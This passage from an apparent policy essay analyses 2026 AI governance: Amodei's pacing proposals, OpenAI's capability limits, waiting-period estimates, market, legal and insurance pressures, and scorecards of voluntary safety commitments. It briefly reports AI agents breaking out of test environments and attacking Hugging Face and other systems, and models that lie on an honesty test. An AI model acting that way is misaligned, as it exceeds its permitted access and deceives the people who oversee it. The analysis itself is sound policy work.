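Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, questioned the story behind Coxon's departure. The options Coxon gave up make a financial motive unlikely. A fairer objection is that he offered a judgement about the companies and did not reveal a hidden incident. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate. It is not unusual in the field, though that does not make it reliable. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing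 control.

The insiders' other claims are stronger evidence because they concern things insiders can observe directly. Hubinger was in a position to know whether Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he had strong commercial reasons not to say it lacked one.

### What the companies offered

Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. One reason he gave was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that the behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian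 ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Their job is to check that it follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they will have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and may publish without its editorial control. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

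The right to publish matters most. Anthropic's reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Two other chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, endorsed Dario Amodei's call within two days (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down, as a Google researcher noted in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. Such support helps a government that wants to legislate, but it doesn't oblige the companies to do anything.

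On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them.
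4. **A speed limit.** A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that pass certain capability thresholds can't go ahead unless safety and security have improved to match.

The government could block a release, or even internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted the federal law to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed giving companies immunity from lawsuits in return for compliance.

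Amodei also announced two voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and wanted companies to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They suggested perplexity as the measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the same idea from Pachocki a week earlier.

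Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum. But it could miss the ability that reasoning models gain in later training, much as earlier thresholds did.

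### How the commitments do on the five tests

The table applies the five tests for a binding standard to each measure.

| Measure | Specific? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Costly to break? | Safe from unilateral change? | Covers rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Mostly | Yes, by the evaluators | Only in reputation | No | No |
| Six-week training delay | The length, but not the safety standard | Only by the evaluators | Only in reputation | No | No |
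| 14-day wait | The length, but not which models count | Only by the evaluators | Only in reputation | No | No |
| Amodei's five principles, if enacted | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the government blocks models | Yes | Yes, within US jurisdiction |
| OpenAI's capability limits | No, because they have no numbers | Possibly | No | No | Only if rivals agree |

Using evaluators is the most valuable of the voluntary measures because they can check the others. By November they had started work at Anthropic. The company could still end the arrangement, but if it expelled evaluators who were free to publish, people would ask why.

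The training delay is harder to judge from outside. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. SB 53 might protect that person, because it forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but only if they were a covered employee and reported to an authority instead of posting on X.

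Amodei's principles would come close to a binding standard if Congress enacted them, but for now they are an outline by one company's chief executive. It would also still be difficult to decide when a risk is unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that current science is good enough to avoid contested judgements. Lifland would still give the government the power to decide, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

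OpenAI's proposal does worst because it leaves everything to be negotiated. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on the limits. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that shares the proposal's title, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since an agreed measure would make it possible to set a number, but OpenAI can't break the rule until somebody sets one.

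### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Commercially, he may be right. If the delay postpones a release by six weeks, and an earlier release would have added 5% to weekly revenue, as in the earlier example, the delay would cost about $470 million at Anthropic's October run rate. But investors seemed unworried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

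The effect on safety looks much smaller. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop research, so its staff and existing models can keep improving the methods they will use in January.

The waiting periods would do more if companies applied them to every new model throughout the period of rapid progress. The last column below comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the other columns come from Lifland.

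| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. All these figures come from versions of the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Even so, the estimated delays are well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström writes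 that the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

### Whether the staff caused the changes

The sequence of events looks like cause and effect, but several other pressures were acting on the companies at the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic proposes that the law require independent evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role in the Hugging Face attack |
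| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay and commits to embedded evaluators |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the training delay, and OpenAI proposes capability limits |

Coxon can't have given Amodei the idea of outside evaluation, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already recommended in June that the law require developers to engage independent evaluators. In an essay that month, Amodei argued that the evidence of AI's risks had become undeniable, and gave the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as his main example. By September, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents under an agreement with the company. But letting evaluators in without a law goes further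 than recommending one. The resignation probably affected when Anthropic took that step, and perhaps how generous the terms were. It is less likely to explain why Anthropic wanted evaluators at all.

The effect of the July statement is easier to trace. Amodei, who had signed it, took his essay's title and central idea from it and linked to it. Pachocki had also signed, and four months later he proposed limits that his company then adopted as its position. Both men run the companies concerned, so this was hardly employees forcing management to act. The statement seems to have worked more by showing senior people at rival labs that they agreed with one another.

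The training delay is the hardest to attribute. Amodei wrote that neither a safety or security incident nor any credible concern about one had prompted it, and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". If so, the delay was not a direct response to an alarming result. His statement does not rule out pressure from staff, the prospect of a Democratic Congress or a wish to reassure the public. The delay came nearly twelve weeks after Coxon's resignation, which leaves time for many other causes.

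Comparing companies doesn't show whether staff pressure works either. Anthropic had the largest share of signatories and made the most concrete commitments. But it has always presented itself as the cautious lab, so it attracts people who would sign such a statement and managers who would make such commitments without pressure from staff.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of influence, because researchers there had a specific objection that could change a decision managers still had to make. OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed internal warnings a few months earlier, so even specific objections do not always succeed. The summer's pressure also did not stop the race to build more powerful models. Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month after the employees' statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

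### Whether good practice spreads through hiring

Amodei believes employees also improve companies by choosing where to work. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. "Almost without fail", he writes in his November essay, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls the wider process a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete for talent, customers and good publicity by being more responsible.

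Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but doubts how much rivals can learn from it, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice without caring much about it. Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that the strategy as a whole encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate.

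In the earlier example of two companies, each earned $14 million more by releasing early than by waiting, whatever the other did. If waiting attracted researchers worth more than $14 million to a company, both companies would do better to wait, even without a law. That is plausible if a few leading researchers are worth several million dollars each. But the reward for releasing early grows with revenue. At Anthropic's October run rate, it was about $78 million a week. The expected cost of accidents offsets $5 million of that, so the researchers attracted by waiting would have to be worth more than $73 million.

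Candidates also have to notice the difference. They can find out whether a company lets evaluators publish freely, but not whether its managers quietly shortened a safety test. Hiring is therefore more likely to spread visible practices, while competition weakens those that outsiders can't see. Embedded evaluators are visible enough to test Amodei's theory, but the agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September encouraged similar arrangements. If rivals now admit evaluators, they may be responding to the government rather than to job candidates.

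## Pressure from customers, investors, insurers and courts

An alarming result can cost a developer money even without a new law. Customers may leave, investors may sell their shares, injured people may sue and insurers may refuse cover. These losses are L in the earlier deterrence formula. They don't always lead a company to improve safety, because it can sometimes limit them more cheaply with better publicity.

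### Customers and government contracts

A developer is most exposed to pressure from customers when a few of them provide much of its income. Anthropic relies on a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for a large part of its revenue, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A customer of that size could refuse to renew its contract until it had seen the safety test results. This would improve safety if the customer cared about the danger, could tell a safer model from a more dangerous one, and could switch to another supplier.

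Customers may not care about dangers to other people. A business that pays for a coding agent worries that the agent will delete its files, but it may not worry about a model breaking into a stranger's server during a test, because the stranger bears the harm.

Sales figures give little sign that customers left in 2026. Anthropic's revenue run rate roughly quadrupled between early in the year and the end of October, although in that period the company disclosed four break-ins by its models. Revenue might have grown faster without the break-ins, but losing a few accounts would have little effect on a company growing at that rate.

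A government can also be a large customer, and it may not want AI companies to be more cautious. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

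A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic lost a major customer because it kept a restriction, not because its models were dangerous. It warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

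Reputational damage also spreads to companies that did nothing wrong. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm its business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares such an event to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident that damaged the reputation of the whole US nuclear industry.

Suppose an incident would cost the AI industry $1 billion in lost business, and the developer responsible would bear 30% of that loss. That developer would not spend $400 million to prevent the incident, because it would save only $300 million, even though preventing it would leave the industry as a whole $600 million better off. The problem shrinks if customers blame the right company, which they can do only if they know whose model was responsible.

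### Share prices

The best-known measurement of how disclosure affects share prices comes from pollution reporting. Since 1987, US law has required industrial plants to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which first appeared in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether the figures were news to journalists and investors.

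Hamilton used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of an announcement with the return it would normally have had, given what the market did that day. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM).

R is the share's actual return, M is the market's return, and α and β, which researchers estimate from earlier trading, describe how the share usually moves with the market. If α is zero and β is 1.2, a share should fall 1.2% on a day when the market falls 1%. If the share falls 3% instead, its abnormal return is −1.8%.

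The more pollution a company reported, the more likely journalists were to write about it. Companies in the inventory also had negative abnormal returns, losing an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of publication. A later event study, *News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information Disclosure*, found that negative environmental news reduced companies' value by 1.2% on average.

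A 1.2% fall in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion costs its shareholders $12 billion, but the company itself loses nothing directly. The fall affects managers if they own shares, or if the company needs to sell new shares to raise money or pays its staff in shares. AI developers are unusually exposed because they pay researchers partly in shares and raise huge sums for computers. But a lower share price improves safety only if investors can compare companies' safety and managers expect safer conduct to raise the price again.

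The Environmental Protection Agency credited public disclosure, and the scrutiny by citizens' groups and journalists that followed, with leading industry to cut emissions. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, treats this as a belief that needs testing, since most of the earlier evidence concerned share prices rather than emissions. Emissions could also have fallen because of other environmental rules.

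The inventory also let investors rank companies, because every plant covered by the law had to report on the same list of chemicals. Investors can't rank AI developers this way, since each developer chooses which incidents to publish.

No comparable measurement exists for the AI incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they disclosed their models' break-ins in July, and Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November. Google and Meta were already on the stock market, but they earn most of their money from businesses other than AI.

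| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's share price | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Fell 8.5% | A broad sell-off in AI shares |
| 24 November | Fell below $83 | No clear cause |
| 30 November | Rose about 16%, to $106.45 | The training delay; rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption |
| 3 December | Reached a record $123.18 during the day | News about cryptography; expected entry into the Nasdaq-100 index |

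The first fall probably had little to do with safety at Anthropic. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) describes a general retreat from AI companies. Reuters' *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) called the listing a proxy for investors' bets on AI as a whole. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause of the second fall was not immediately clear.

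The rise on 30 November followed the announcement of the training delay, but it may have had other causes. Rumours about encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and investors may have taken them as a sign of a very capable model. The shares had also risen by more than 10% in the previous session, before the announcement, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

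An event study couldn't separate these causes because it needs a long trading history to estimate α and β, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days. The evidence shows only that investors did not visibly punish a short delay. If that holds for longer delays, chief executives will find it harder to argue that shareholders would never accept one.

The record high on 3 December is just as hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) connects it with news about cryptography, while the German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) points to the company's upcoming entry into the Nasdaq-100. Funds that track the index have to buy shares of every company in it, whatever their managers think of its safety.

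### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Existing law can sometimes punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise. The person suing has to show that the broken promise also amounted to deception or breach of contract. The main routes in the United States are these:

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive claims to consumers | The Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general under similar state laws | The claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and it mattered to their decisions |
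| Securities fraud | Investors who bought or sold shares | The company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors; it knew this or was reckless; investors relied on it and lost money as a result |
| Misleading prospectus | Investors who bought shares issued under it | The prospectus contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact; they need not prove intent |
| Breach of contract | Usually the other party to the contract | A valid contract existed; they kept their side of it; the company did not, and they lost something as a result |

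US courts generally don't hold companies liable for vague promises such as "We take safety seriously". They treat such language as "puffery", which reasonable people do not rely on, because it makes no factual claim that could be proved false. A company could be liable for saying "We tested this model's hacking ability before release", because its own records could show that the statement was false.

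"We will hold back a model that is too dangerous" falls in between. It states an intention, so a company that meant it and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. Companies also reserve the right to revise their safety frameworks, which makes a public revision even harder to challenge.

Eight state attorneys general are already trying the first route. On 14 October 2026, they sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite its age rating for the ChatGPT app, its unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, and its admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa's attorney general also makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

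The computing pledge is easier to check than the age rating, because OpenAI should know how much computing power its safety researchers received. But the states would probably struggle to show that consumers chose ChatGPT because of the pledge. Parents plausibly relied on the age rating, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot is suitable for a 13-year-old. Most of the harms in these cases involve conversations with users, so a victory might improve protections for children without making OpenAI contain its test agents better.

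In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm. The groups want a court order rather than compensation. An order against all five companies would avoid restraining one developer while leaving its rivals unrestrained.

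The groups face at least two difficulties. Under this law, private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice they object to, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The groups' complaint also relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about AI, which help show that the companies knew of the danger but undermine any claim that they hid it. The groups will probably do better arguing that the conduct was unlawful or unfair than that it was deceptive.

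Candid warnings are an even stronger defence against claims by investors. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* described a hypothetical risk factor saying that a company's products might bring about the collapse of civilisation. A month later, Anthropic's prospectus contained 93 pages of risk factors and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who bought shares after reading that warning can't easily claim that the company hid the risk from them.

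Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors. This is mostly because securities law is designed to protect people from investing on false information. A company can therefore comply by accurately describing a danger that it continues to create.

Securities law puts more pressure on a company that conceals something that has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for presenting security failures as a future possibility when it had already found one in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed AI developer would run a similar risk if it warned investors that its models "could" break into outside systems while hiding that one already had. But shareholders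 suing for fraud would have to show that the concealment caused their losses. That can be difficult because price movements can be hard to explain, as they were in Anthropic's first two weeks of trading.

Contracts can make a vague promise precise. A safety framework published on a company's website is usually not a contract, because the public gives nothing in return for it. A large customer could require in its purchase agreement that the developer report any break-in within 72 hours, and that the customer may cancel and recover its money if the developer fails to do so. The developer couldn't change that term without the customer's agreement, but the customer could waive it in return for a discount, and members of the public normally couldn't enforce it.

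### Lawsuits after someone is hurt

People who suffer harm can sue even if the company broke no promise. In a negligence case, they must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict product liability, they must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The family argues that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also say that OpenAI blocked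 requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm. If a court accepts this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the precaution was impractical.

The San Francisco court has not yet decided *Raine*. In February 2026, it ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to proceed together, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. More families have sued since, and on 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still described the company's legal responsibility as an open question.

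OpenAI began changing ChatGPT before a court had ruled on the Raines' lawsuit. On the day they sued, it published plans to improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach. It introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced these changes, although OpenAI was also facing questions from journalists, regulators and Congress. OpenAI can still weaken these protections unless a judgment or settlement obliges it to keep them.

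Companies also have defences. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Alarming results can weaken such a defence. After the summer of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent leaving a badly secured test environment and attacking another company.

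But most of the 2026 incidents injured nobody, and US courts often refuse to award damages in negligence cases for purely financial losses. So a near miss that ought to change a developer's behaviour may give nobody a strong case. After a catastrophe, the company may not have enough money to pay for the damage.

### When insurers can act as regulators

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and each year there is a 0.1% chance of an accident causing $300 billion in damage. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. It is worth taking for society, because it prevents an average of $150 million in damage a year. But the company can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of only $25 million a year, which isn't enough to justify the cost.

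If the law required the company to buy insurance for the full $300 billion, a premium that just covered the expected damage would be $300 million a year. Taking the precaution would cut the premium to $150 million, so the precaution would now be worthwhile for the company. But the insurer has to be able to check that the company takes it. If it can't, the premium stays the same either way and the company saves nothing by being careful. Insurance would then make the problem worse, which economists call moral hazard.

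Trout argues that insurers act as useful regulators only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, inspect them, make them pay part of any loss, refuse cover to those that ignore safety standards, and fund safety research. But some underprice risk to win customers, accept a checklist instead of real precautions, or help policyholders avoid liability by hiding information.

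Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers harmed by a product can stop buying it, which already gives the company a reason to be careful, but a stranger harmed by an escaped AI agent has no such influence. Young companies with optimistic founders are also likely to underestimate rare disasters, and competition pushes them to spend on capabilities before safety.

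Useful insurance for these disasters is unlikely to develop without government help. Trout proposes a law that would require insurance only for catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally the developers would own this insurer together, as a mutual, so each would help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to care about their safety. The law would also forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger market for AI insurance but did not fund the paper.

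The current insurance market is far from this. Semafor put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though the figures were disputed. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims instead, which would leave no outside insurer to inspect them or set conditions.

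Insurers are reluctant partly because they lack reliable data on AI losses. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 should help somewhat, since they show how often agents get out of tests and which safeguards fail, but they are much less useful for estimating the cost of a catastrophe. Insurers had similar trouble with cyberattacks in the 2010s, suffered heavy losses, and then raised prices and narrowed their cover. They may not be able to adjust in the same way after an AI accident large enough to bankrupt them.

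Insurers have the most power where companies can't operate without insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to insurance, Iran's oil exports fell sharply. AI developers, by contrast, can train and release models without catastrophe insurance.

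Even a legal requirement to carry insurance might not be enough, because the risk may be too large to insure fully. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the entire insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose insurers could provide only $30 billion of cover in the earlier example. The precaution would then save the company about $15 million in premiums and $25 million in expected losses of its own. This total of about $40 million is well below the precaution's $100 million cost, so the company would take the precaution only if a law required it directly.

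## What companies promised and what they kept

AI developers have promised many precautions that no law requires. Researchers and watchdog groups have compared some of these promises with what the companies later did or disclosed. The companies did best on promises that required little of them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. It scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined only in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the exact wording of the commitments. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the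 weights.

A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

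| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

These scores average 52.5%, which the published abstract of Wang and colleagues gives as 52% and another version as 53%.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and none earned more than two of the three points. (The 22.9% given in the body of the paper can't be right, because eleven zeros and at most two thirds for each of the other five companies allow an average of at most 20.8%.) The commitment to reward outsiders for finding faults averaged 34%, with eight companies at zero. Those zeros are odd, because a bounty works only if people know about it.

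Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, but eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce images or sound, and most of those eight got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported on what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

### Why a score for disclosure is not a score for behaviour

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company might also have good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description of its defences could help an attacker. But at least one company earned each of the three security points, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

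A company that does 27 of the 30 things but publishes evidence of 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that does only those 15 and publishes evidence of them all.

The scores can also overstate a company's performance, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

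A high score also doesn't show that a commitment changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the companies kept some of those promises without changing much.

Asking the companies directly produced similar results. For a 2024 article cited by Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review contacted the original seven signatories, and six answered. The article found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and letting outsiders report faults. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the pattern more believable.

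The closest recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index from July 2026, which found that companies' safety frameworks were fuller but had "weak teeth". The index covers safety practices more broadly, so it can't show whether companies have become better at keeping their 2023 promises. It suggests that the wording problem persisted when companies moved from general commitments to frameworks.

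### Three disputed releases

Safety frameworks should be easier to check than the White House commitments because they tie specific findings to specific actions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to these frameworks and possible violations of them. Gallagher draws on that work in an article that describes disputes over releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity, and Gallagher writes that under OpenAI's framework this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

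OpenAI said the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's defence is weak even if its reading is correct. If OpenAI couldn't measure the ability, it couldn't know the model lacked it. A cautious company would have applied the safeguards until it could rule the ability out. No outside body had the authority to settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

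The dispute over Google concerns an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. Google released the update on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a summary of the model and its tests. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1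 Pro.

If Google did run the further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but the public still couldn't see those tests. The first explanation is harder to defend, because a score that has more than doubled looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it.

xAI's commitment was the most precise of the three. Its framework of August 2025, which came six months after the deadline that the company had accepted in Seoul, barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

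xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just below the limit of 50%. (Gallagher calls this score an "honesty rate", but it meets the limit only if it measures lying.) If the test had 1,000 questions, chance could easily move the score by three percentage points, so a second run might have put the model over the limit. The limit was also lenient, since a model could lie in nearly half of its answers and still pass. xAI's rule was specific enough for outsiders to notice the violation, but it had no penalty.

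### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally went further than most frameworks. It defined capability levels and the protections each one required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

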